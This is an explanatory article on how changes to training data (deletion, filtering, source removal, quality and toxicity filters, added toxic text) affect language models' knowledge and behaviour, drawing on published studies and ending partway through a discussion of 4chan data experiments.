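# How Adding and Removing Training Data Changes What Language Models Can Do

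## How does training data become a model's abilities?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers collect a very large body of text, the training corpus, and run a procedure that adjusts the model until its predictions fit that text. The model's abilities, including its grammar and medical knowledge, come from this process rather than from rules and facts written by hand, so changing the text also changes what the model can do. A new version is usually trained with newer web pages, different filters or another mix of subjects, and users seldom learn which.

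### Predicting the next token

A model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and they determine how it turns the tokens so far into a probability for each possible next token.

Take the sentence "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding." Warfarin is a widely used blood thinner, ibuprofen an everyday painkiller. Suppose that early in training the model has read as far as "of" and gives "bleeding" (counting it as one token) a probability of 0.02. The penalty for that prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability, about 3.9. At a probability of 0.6 the penalty would have been about 0.5. The average penalty over a whole text is the loss, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for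 training models further, write as

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

where *T* is the number of tokens, *w*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and the sum runs over every position.

After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, which makes "bleeding" a little more probable the next time. The only trace of the sentence is this small change to parameters that the model also uses for millions of other sentences. The same change may raise the probability of "bleeding" in a sentence about warfarin and aspirin, and this spillover is how a model learns to handle sentences that nobody has written before.

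Training condenses a large amount of data into a much smaller set of weights. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which describes a family of six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), released 21.6 terabytes of training data. The weights of its largest model take up 758 gigabytes, less than a twenty-eighth of that. Models memorise some of their training text almost word for word, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), but most of what a useful model learns is more general.

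### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers train language models in stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) formalises this as a sequence in which each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Each stage therefore changes the same parameters that hold the results of all earlier training, which is why later data can damage earlier abilities.

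Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The K2 Team pretrained their largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. If a user asks it whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, it may well produce another question, because on web forums one question often follows another.

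Many developers now add an intermediate stage, called mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen corpus. For the same K2 model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens and emphasized long documents, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions this way, merged their weights into one model, and finished with a round of supervised fine-tuning. One of the five was trained to follow instructions and to abstain, meaning to hold back from answering in some cases.

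People use a language model through a system built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the two: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Systems often include filters that block certain questions or answers. After release, companies keep updating both the model and the system, commonly by fine-tuning the model again or connecting it to a database of recent facts, because repeating all of pretraining would cost too much.

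### What happens when a developer deletes a document

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it responds to a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports that 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, while 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 44% and 27%.

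A trained model has no database entries that a developer could delete to remove particular answers. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains, in describing the company's chatbot, Claude, that models do not store text like a database and cannot access the original data once trained. If a developer deletes every page about warfarin from the corpus after training, the model's parameters and answers remain unchanged. The answers change only if the developer trains a new model on the reduced corpus or trains the old model further.

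Deleting training data does not change a model that has already been trained on it, as OpenAI's handling of two book collections illustrates. Books1 and Books2 supplied about 67 billion tokens, or 16% of the training data, for OpenAI's model GPT-3, according to ITC.ua's *OpenAI destroyed 100,000 books used to train GPT-3*. In a letter to the court hearing authors' copyright claims, OpenAI (2025) stated that it had also trained GPT-3.5 on a subset of them, and that it removed both collections from its systems in July 2022, before it had decided to launch ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, still shaped by the deleted books, then served ChatGPT's users until early 2023, by OpenAI's account. OpenAI later recovered copies and gave them to the plaintiffs, which did not change the model either. OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit and withholds its reasons for the removal, but the point here depends only on the order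 of events.

The same limit applies to people's own conversations. A Claude user can withdraw permission for training on past chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company then excludes those chats from future training runs, but models already trained or in training retain what they learned from them. People who never used Claude can ask Anthropic to erase personal data it gathered from public websites. Anthropic acknowledges that it has limited ability to find one person's information in its training data, and it asks instead for the prompt and a screenshot of the answer containing the information.

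Training a new model from scratch without the unwanted text is the cleanest remedy, and researchers often call it the "gold standard". But retraining discards all the earlier work and is often too expensive for today's largest models. Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks because retraining also guarantees less than the name suggests, since a model generalises beyond its training data. Developers can remove every page that contains a certain phone number, and the new model may still produce that number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. Similarly, a model trained without any sentence that mentions warfarin and ibuprofen together may still produce "bleeding" from sentences about other blood thinners and other painkillers. The expense of retraining led to a field called unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model without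 starting again.

The 45% are partly right, though. When a chatbot searches the web before it replies, it does look something up, and if the page disappears, the answer may change the same day. That happens because the system gives the model different material, while the model itself stays the same.

### How the data change between versions

Developers can add text, filter text out, change the proportions of the mix, or leave the corpus unchanged and fine-tune the finished model. The added text often comes from newer web pages, but it can also be synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining data are synthetic. Filters work on one document at a time. For example, a classifier scores each page for toxicity or quality, and the developer removes every page on the wrong side of a threshold.

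To learn how a choice about training data affects a model, researchers have to train a separate model on each version of the data. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models, starting from one of two public corpora and changing one thing at a time. In some runs they used a web snapshot from another year, in others they removed the pages that a toxicity or quality classifier flagged, and in others they left out a whole kind of source. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, about 1/250 as many as the largest K2 model. Controlled studies in this field typically use models this small because few groups could afford 28 pretraining runs at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

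Changes in the proportions of training data are harder to notice, because they don't require adding anything to the corpus or removing anything from it. The mid-training mix in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is 90% new data (45% coding, 30% science and mathematics, and 15% general knowledge) and 10% text kept from pretraining. Beam's developers kept the pretraining text to preserve the model's base knowledge, a precaution that makes sense only if they expected training on the new data to weaken that knowledge.

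In practice, adding or removing one kind of data also changes the shares of the others. If a developer trains on a fixed number of tokens, adding a trillion tokens of code means training on a trillion fewer tokens of something else. Filtering out forum posts raises the share of everything that remains. A version history that lists only "more code" may therefore leave out an unintended reduction in medical text.

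Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has abilities, and it can weaken or hide them. Changing the pretraining corpus instead requires training a new model, which starts with no abilities to lose but may fail to acquire some that its predecessor had.

### Four ways for an answer to disappear

A pharmacist might use the same chatbot for two years and always get a sound answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, then one morning get no answer. This could have happened in four quite different ways.

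The company may have replaced the model with one it trained from scratch, on data from which a filter against bad medical advice had removed most pages about prescription drugs. In that case, the new model *never learned* the ability. Rewording the question will not help much, because training never pushed the model's parameters towards the answer, although the model may still guess correctly from what it learned about related drugs. The reliable fix is to supply the missing text, either through more training or by pasting a page about warfarin into the conversation.

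Or the company kept the old model and trained it further, perhaps on legal contracts, to please another group of customers. The new updates changed parameters that the warfarin answer depended on and *overwrote* it. Chen and colleagues call this a collision between new and old knowledge, and a sharp decline of this kind is known as catastrophic forgetting. The pages about warfarin had been in the corpus, and the model had learned from them.

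A third company, worried about lawsuits, fine-tunes the model to decline questions about combining medicines and recommend a doctor. This *suppresses* the ability. The parameters can still produce "bleeding", but the model tends not to give that answer. Anthropic similarly trains Claude not to repeat private personal details that may have been in its training data, even if a user asks for them.

Finally, a model may seem to have lost an ability when nothing in it has changed. The company may have switched off web search, put a filter in front of the model, or started sending short questions to a smaller, cheaper one. The difference may also be due to chance, since chatbots sometimes give different answers to identical questions. A test can also give a false impression of loss if its scoring program accepts only the word "bleeding" and the model writes "haemorrhage".

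Bogen and colleagues count both of the last two cases, external filters and retrained habits, as output suppression. It is more useful here to separate them by whether the model's weights change, because a company can restore the old answers at once by removing a filter, while getting around a habit stored in the weights takes further training or an inventive user.

### Why a refusal is not evidence of ignorance

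A model's capability is what it can do when prompted well or trained lightly to bring the ability out, while its behaviour is what it usually does. The pharmacist sees only behaviour, including refusals, which developers often build in deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Rephrasing would not work if the model's parameters held nothing on the subject.

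A model needs some knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it selectively. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter meant to block pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so a system that reliably withholds the character must contain information about him somewhere. Likewise, a model that declines questions about warfarin but answers questions about vitamins has learned to tell them apart. But that takes far less knowledge than understanding how warfarin interacts with ibuprofen, and a cautious model might also decline a question about a drug the user made up. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence about whether a model has detailed knowledge of a subject or lacks it.

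A correct answer is better evidence, but the model may have taken it from a web page or from the user's own message. If neither source is available, repeated success on facts that are hard to guess shows capability, but a failure may mean only that nobody has found the right prompt.

For this reason, researchers often give a model some training before they test it. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on the same examples for each task, so any systematic difference in the scores had to come from pretraining. But enough fine-tuning will teach a model an ability it didn't get from pretraining. To avoid this, a careful tester of the pharmacist's chatbot would fine-tune it on questions about drugs other than warfarin, then ask it something specific to warfarin, such as why suddenly eating more spinach weakens the drug's effect.

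## What does a model lose when part of its training data is left out?

A model trained on only part of a corpus does not always know less than one trained on all of it. Many facts appear on too many pages for an ordinary filter to remove, and some appear on so few that the model would not have learned them anyway. The model mainly loses facts that it would only just have learned from the full corpus, and the share of documents removed is a poor guide to how many of those facts are lost.

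### A common fact and a rare one

Suppose a developer filters out every page that contains a word from a list of sexual terms, which removes 8% of all pages. Ten thousand pages in the corpus mention that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. The listed words appear on those pages about as often as on others, so the filter removes about 800 of them and leaves about 9,200.

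In rare cases, warfarin also kills patches of skin, often on the breasts, buttocks or thighs. To use invented numbers, suppose that 25 pages describe this side effect and 23 of them use the word "breast". If "breast" is on the list, only two pages remain. A filter that removed 8% of documents at random would have left about 23.

The damage is so uneven because pages about a rare subject tend to use the same vocabulary and often come from the same few websites. A filtering rule that removes one of these pages is therefore likely to remove the rest. The ibuprofen warning, by contrast, appears in news stories, forum posts, patient leaflets and textbooks, so a single rule is unlikely to remove every mention of it.

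Real corpora contain a few very common names and many rare ones. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often 215 countries and territories appear in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2-13B, an open model. A few, including the United States and France, appear very often, while the vast majority appear far less. The counts roughly follow Zipf's law. In its simplest form, the tenth most common name appears about a tenth as often as the most common one.

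### How many mentions a model needs

Whether the 23 missing pages matter depends on how recall grows with the number of mentions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to measure this on a large scale. They searched several public corpora with software that recognises the names of people, places and things, and counted the documents that named both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its corpus held around ten such documents, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000.

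That is roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, going from 10,000 pages to 9,200 would lower performance by less than half a point, while going from 25 pages to 2 would lower it by about 11 points if the slope still holds below ten documents.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, which suggests that rare facts are not simply harder. To test the effect directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and sampled 100 questions from each frequency band. They then deleted every document relevant to any of those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on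 questions that had had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. The retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps, but that made it only slightly worse overall.

A model that small would probably not have learned the skin side effect from 25 pages, so filtering them out makes no difference to what it knows about it. A much larger model might have learned it from those pages, so filtering them out could leave that model without this knowledge.

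Larger models do reach further into rare material. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the publications existed and the details were right. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 and fitted this equation to 16 of the models:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

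Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β, so a model ten times larger makes up for a topic with about 1/1,600 as many works. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which had about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32 works.

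The equation explains 60% of the variation, but the evidence for it is correlational. Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they used the number of published works as a stand-in for mentions in that data. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, but the others tested it against human reviewers and excluded the co-founder's ratings.

Document counts probably overstate how many mentions a model needs to learn a fact. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of their matched documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids this problem by using invented facts, so the number of exposures to each fact is known. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. If a third of the 9,200 surviving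 ibuprofen pages state the fact outright, the model is still exposed to it about 3,000 times, well past the point where accuracy levelled off. The filter could remove half of those pages without much effect.

Below the plateau, a small reduction can have a large effect. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a threshold frequency for learning facts that is related to model size by a power law. A filter that lowers a fact's frequency from just above one model's threshold to just below it could therefore stop that model from learning the fact at all, while a bigger model still learns it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) estimates that a model with about a billion parameters robustly learned the facts in a single inserted text only once material from that text made up about 0.003% of the training data, or one token in 33,000. Few rare facts come close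 to that share of a web corpus.

*LMEnt* (2025), which tracked a model of similar size through pretraining, found that the number of mentions alone did not determine which facts the model learned and which it forgot. When a fact appeared in training may also matter. A model may also encode a rare fact but fail to recall it when asked. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the strongest models encode more than 95% of the facts in its benchmark, and their recall failures are concentrated in rare facts and in questions that reverse the usual direction. Simple quizzes can therefore overstate how many rare facts a frontier model is missing.

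### Leaving out a whole source

Developers also drop whole sources, for example after a licensing dispute. Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of this with the Pile, a public corpus of 22 sources that they grouped into nine kinds. They trained one model on everything and nine others that each lacked one kind. All ten trained for the same number of steps, enough to process about 185 billion tokens, regardless of corpus size. They then fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers, and scored it on 27 question-answering datasets. The table gives the change in score relative to the model trained on the whole Pile.

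| Source left out | Share of the Pile | Change in average score | Change on the closest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 27% | −4.8 | web: −6.2 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | books: +1.0 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.4 | web: −4.1 |
| PubMed (biomedical articles) | 15% | −1.2 | biomedical: −5.8 |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6 | none |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | Wikipedia: −1.3 |
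| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | none |
| Academic | 13% | +0.2 | academic: +2.2 |
| Social (chat logs, emails, subtitles) | 1% | +0.4 | none |

Size explains little here. Leaving out books, 7% of the corpus, did far more harm than leaving out code and mathematics, at 19%.

Removing a source also doesn't necessarily remove its subject from the training data. The model did slightly better on the academic tests without the academic sources, but it did 5.9 worse on those tests without Common Crawl. Longpre and colleagues suggest that general web pages and books cover so many topics that plenty of academic material remains when the academic collection is removed. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, who deleted the pages about a fact wherever they occurred and found that accuracy fell sharply on well-documented questions.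 Leaving out the biomedical articles, however, lowered scores on the biomedical tests by 5.8, more than the 4.6 lost without Common Crawl, presumably because the open web has less material to replace them.

The choice of tests also makes some of the removals look less harmful than they are. The academic collection consisted mostly of research papers in subjects such as mathematics, physics and philosophy, while the "academic" tests are largely school science exams and reading comprehension. A model could lose most of what it knew about algebraic topology and still score just as well. None of the 27 datasets tests whether a model can write a computer program, so the tiny change after removing code doesn't show whether the model still could. The book tests consist of a single dataset. Because of the expense, Longpre and colleagues also did only one training run for each condition, and a change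 of 0.2 could easily be chance.

A different corpus does not necessarily supply the missing rare facts either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora assembled by different methods and ranked the same trivia questions by how many relevant documents each corpus contained. The rankings were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A developer who replaces one large web collection with another will therefore mostly keep the same common facts and miss the same rare ones.

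### Learning from traces and hints

A model can also learn something that a filter was supposed to have removed. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on English documents, some of which contained a little French, such as the quotation "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". Rathi and Radford (2026) recount in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that researchers could still get basic French out of the model. A filter that judges whole documents would have kept these pages because they are almost entirely in English. A model can learn much more from scattered French than from one stray sentence about a drug, because the French snippets reinforce each other and French shares much of its vocabulary with English.

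A model can sometimes infer a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether language models can work out censored information from hints scattered across many training documents. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed one. No single distance was enough to locate the unnamed city, but the model could then state that it was Paris and use this to answer further questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could also report whether the coin was biased.

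The city task supplied many clues that all pointed to one answer. The model had to connect an unfamiliar label to Paris, and it had already learned where Paris was and what it was like. That is easier than discovering something new about the world, so these results don't show that models routinely infer information that filters remove.

The skin side effect is an intermediate case. A filter that removes pages containing the word "breast" would keep most pages explaining that warfarin briefly depletes one of the body's own anti-clotting proteins, and most pages on what happens to skin when clots block its blood supply. A strong model might combine these facts when a doctor asks the right question, but it would be much less likely to raise the side effect unprompted.

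### Why quality filters help although they remove text

Removing pages from the training data can improve a model, and developers routinely discard large parts of the web for this reason. A common kind of quality classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles a reference collection. Longpre and colleagues used one that Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models. Its "quality" score measures only how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

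Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with a quality classifier at four levels of strictness. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the data raised the average question-answering score by 2.5 points. The strictest filter kept only 46% of the data, but the average was still 0.7 points above the unfiltered baseline. Removing the highest-scoring 27% instead lowered the average by 3.1 points. Filtering the same corpus for toxicity lowered the average at every setting except the mildest.

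The gain makes sense because each model trains for a fixed number of steps. Removing pages such as lists of advertising keywords leaves more steps for pages such as encyclopedia articles. The mildest filter helped most, though, which suggests that the stricter ones also removed pages worth keeping.

The benefits were uneven and hard to predict. The mildest filter raised biomedical scores by 6.1 and academic scores by 6.4, although the classifier ranks biomedical and academic writing among the lowest in quality. Scores on the book test fell under every filter, by as much as 6.7 under the strictest, although books rank near the top. Longpre and colleagues also warn that such filters may remove much useful specialised text because it does not resemble an encyclopedia. Most pages about the skin side effect would be clinical case reports, which are specialised text of this kind.

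Filtering still improves newer models trained on moderate amounts of data. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports training several sizes of Google's Gemma 3 architecture from scratch on 172 billion tokens of web text. On eight common tests, models trained on filtered text did significantly better than models trained on a random sample of the same size.

But a higher test score doesn't mean that the model has learned the reference collection better. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, looked at what these classifiers actually select. An ideal classifier gives a page *x* the score

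*s*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) / (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where *p*_ref is the probability of finding such a page in the reference collection and *p*_web the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. A page that is very typical of the reference collection but just as typical of the web scores only 0.5. The filter therefore favours pages that are unlike the web, which is different from favouring the pages most like the reference.

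Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text. As the filter tightened, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, while loss on the reference collection usually fell at first and then rose again. With two of the reference collections, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web, even though the filter was supposed to select text like it. The researchers conclude that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and they advise against keeping only a tiny "golden" subset.

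In these experiments, the filtered data always contained enough text to train a model without repeating any. This isolates the effect of quality, but it leaves out the main drawback of a strict filter, which is running out of text.

### When unfiltered text wins

A developer who keeps only a small part of the web and trains for a long time has to show the model the same pages repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) measured this trade-off between quality and repetition in models that match images to captions. It compared training on all of a set of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the best-matched 10%. After 128 million samples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set was ahead by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million samples it had fallen behind, because it had seen each pair more than 30 times and was learning little from further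 repetition.

For text, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took the question to its limit and asked which data would be best if computing power cost nothing. They define the value of a dataset *D* as the lowest loss that any model can reach with it:

*L*\*(*D*) = min over *M*, *N* of loss(*D*, *M*, *N*)

The researchers drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. One version, which kept documents that a classifier recognised as English, retained 28% of the tokens. A set of standard rules called RefinedWeb retained 13%, and a full modern pipeline called DCLM-Baseline retained 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. The researchers trained models of various sizes on the original pool and on each filtered version, then measured loss on three other collections of text.

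Early in training, models trained on the full, unfiltered pool have the highest loss. As training continues, models trained on filtered text stop improving while those trained on the full pool keep improving, until the full pool gives the lowest loss. This happens only when the model is large enough. With 15 million parameters, the full pool showed no sign of overtaking the more loosely filtered sets, even after 100 billion training tokens. With 330 million or more, it overtook all five filtered sets, and larger models reached that point earlier in training.

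The next experiment by Mohri and colleagues makes this less surprising. They added extra web pages to the pool after shuffling the words within each page. This made the smallest model worse, but a model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when they outnumbered the normal text several times over. A shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still puts "France" and "Paris" in the same document, which is the kind of co-occurrence Kandpal and colleagues had counted. Strings of made-up words, which contain no information, did large models little harm. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model with spare capacity can handle junk in components that don't interfere with the rest, and they prove a version of this for a very simple linear model.

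The pools were tiny by commercial standards, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on pools of up to 10 billion tokens. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest pool before unfiltered text gave better results, three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten through the largest. The largest pool is 15 times the size of the smallest, but the model needed about 150 times as much training on it to reach this crossing point. A model with 80 million parameters never reached it on the largest pool.

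The paper extrapolates from these points to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimates that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. It puts the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 2,000 times fewer, and cites a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

The figure comes from two calculations that give the same amount of computation but very different model sizes. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter. Under the paper's rule of six operations per parameter per token, this gives a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the whole collection about 40 times. The other assumes four passes through the collection, which requires about 170 trillion parameters. For comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters.

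The estimate could easily be wrong, since it extrapolates a trend from 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large. Web text from before 2023 contains little AI-generated writing, but the web now has much more. The experiments used a single basic type of model with no post-training. Duplicate pages are rare in a small sample but common in the full collection. False statements are a different problem from noise. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn that error. In a small check of pages on four exam subjects, they found at least ten times as many that supported the correct answer as contradicted it, but the balance could be worse in other subjects.

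Within those limits, the result does not contradict the findings in favour of filters. A filter helps when training time is scarce by selecting the pages most worth spending it on, but when text is scarce it removes pages that a large model could still have learned from. Commercial developers may already face some shortage of text. DCLM-Baseline, applied to the whole collection, leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens. According to Mohri and colleagues, that is less than a trillion-parameter model needs to make the best use of its computing power, even if it reads some of the text more than once. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the English web selection for Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to a trillion parameters, is five times the size of FineWeb-Edu, a popular strictly filtered corpus, and gives better results on tests of knowledge.

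Neither the tests nor the loss measurements would reveal much about the 25 pages on warfarin and skin. Most questions in TriviaQA, the quiz that Kandpal and colleagues used for their main results, concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so a filter could remove every fact with only 25 relevant documents and barely change the score. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) draws harder questions from the text that quality filters discard, because leading models increasingly agree on the answers to common ones. The evidence for a fact there is often spread over several documents that give different accounts of it. If a filter keeps only one of those documents, the model may be able to answer the question but may not have learned that the sources disagree.

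## What happens when toxic or biased text is filtered out?

Developers also remove text because it is abusive or obscene, even when it is well written and informative. In experiments on small models, this makes a base model less likely to write abuse, but also worse at recognising it and slightly worse at answering ordinary questions. Most people use post-trained models, however, and after post-training, a model trained on some toxic text can be less toxic than one trained on very little of it.

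### Word lists, scores and thresholds

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The C4 dataset excludes every page that contains any word on a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". A single obscenity can therefore remove a whole novel, while a page that compares an ethnic group to vermin stays in if it uses none of the listed words.

Longpre and colleagues mostly scored pages with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, instead of matching words. Jigsaw trained it on forum comments that people had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how likely a text is to be toxic, not how toxic it is, so a page full of mild swearing can score higher than a calm argument for violence.

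The threshold strongly affects what such a filter removes. Suppose a racist rant scores 0.97, a crime novel 0.6 and a leaflet on breast cancer 0.35. A threshold of 0.9 removes only the rant, 0.5 also removes the novel, and 0.3 removes all three. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which proposes a detoxification method, uses 0.25 with a different classifier for one of its comparisons.

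Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that the filter flags. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, measured both on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. Perspective's precision was 0.80, but its recall was only 0.51, so it missed about half of the toxic pages. Recall was low partly because the researchers also count health disinformation and guides to fraud as toxic, which Jigsaw did not train Perspective to detect.

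Mendu and colleagues separate toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as clinical guidelines on eating disorders. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a million pages from each of three corpora. It labelled 2.1% of the C4 pages as toxic and 6.8% as topical, compared with 3.9% and 10.6% for FineWeb, a newer web corpus. A filter that treated both kinds as toxic would remove about three topical pages for every toxic one.

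### What filtering did to models trained on C4

Longpre and colleagues started from a version of C4 without the word-list filter. For each of five Perspective thresholds, they removed the pages that scored above it, trained a model on the rest, and ran the same question-answering tests as for their quality filters. To measure toxic output, they had each model write 25 continuations of each harmless snippet of web text and counted the snippets with at least one toxic continuation. To measure recognition of toxic text, they fine-tuned each model to detect hateful or offensive statements in labelled datasets.

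| Pages removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering | Harmless snippets with a toxic continuation | Change in recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 41.8% | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | 41.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | 40.3% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | 34.8% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | 30.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | 19.8% | −5.2% |
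| Any word on the list | 79% | not given | 31.8% | −1.8% |
| Score below 0.06 (least toxic) | 92% | +1.7 | 49.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter removed 39% of the data and cut toxic continuations by more than half. But Perspective both filtered the pages and scored the continuations, so the models may have improved less on kinds of abuse that it misses.

Most of the drop in recognition under the strictest filter comes from DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool classifiers. On its fourth round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 (random guessing would score 50). On Toxigen, a set of subtler but less adversarial statements about minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up the difference.

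The word list worked about as well as the Perspective classifier. It removed 21% of the training data, while the classifier removed 24% at a threshold of 0.5. The resulting models produced similarly toxic output and lost the same amount of their ability to recognize toxic text. This is surprising because Longpre and colleagues describe Perspective as far more accurate than rule-based filters.

The lower question-answering scores may simply reflect the smaller amount of training text, a possibility acknowledged in the paper. The number of training steps was fixed, so the filtered models processed as many tokens, but from fewer different documents. The study has no control model trained on C4 with the same number of pages removed at random, which would have helped to settle this. Size is probably not the whole explanation, since the strictest quality filter removed even more of C4 without lowering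 the average score. Each condition was run only once, so differences of less than a point could also be due to chance.

The flagged pages may have been unusually useful. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores are about two and a half times as long as average, and they score higher for quality than documents with low toxicity scores. In the Pile, books have the most toxic and sexual content of any source and are also among the highest in quality. A strict toxicity threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of C4, while Mendu and colleagues classify only 4.1% of Common Crawl, the raw web collection behind C4, as toxic. The definitions of toxicity differ, but most of the removed text was probably harmless.

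Removing the *least* toxic pages had the opposite effect on every measure. The model answered more questions correctly, recognised toxicity best and wrote the most toxic text. Longpre and colleagues recommend this inverse filter to developers building content moderation tools. More generally, they suggest preserving a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining, since later training can reduce the toxic text it writes.

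### Adding toxic text and removing the toxicity later

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that suggestion in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They added toxic text instead of removing it, so the dataset didn't shrink. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a constant amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The posts made up 0 to 25% of the corpus, in steps of five percentage points.

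This creates the opposite imbalance, because the corpora with more 4chan data were larger (up to 25.7 billion tokens, compared with 20.1 billion). But the researchers also compared models after equal numbers of tokens. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%, so the 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. However, guessing gives 25%, so such a small model had little room to get worse.

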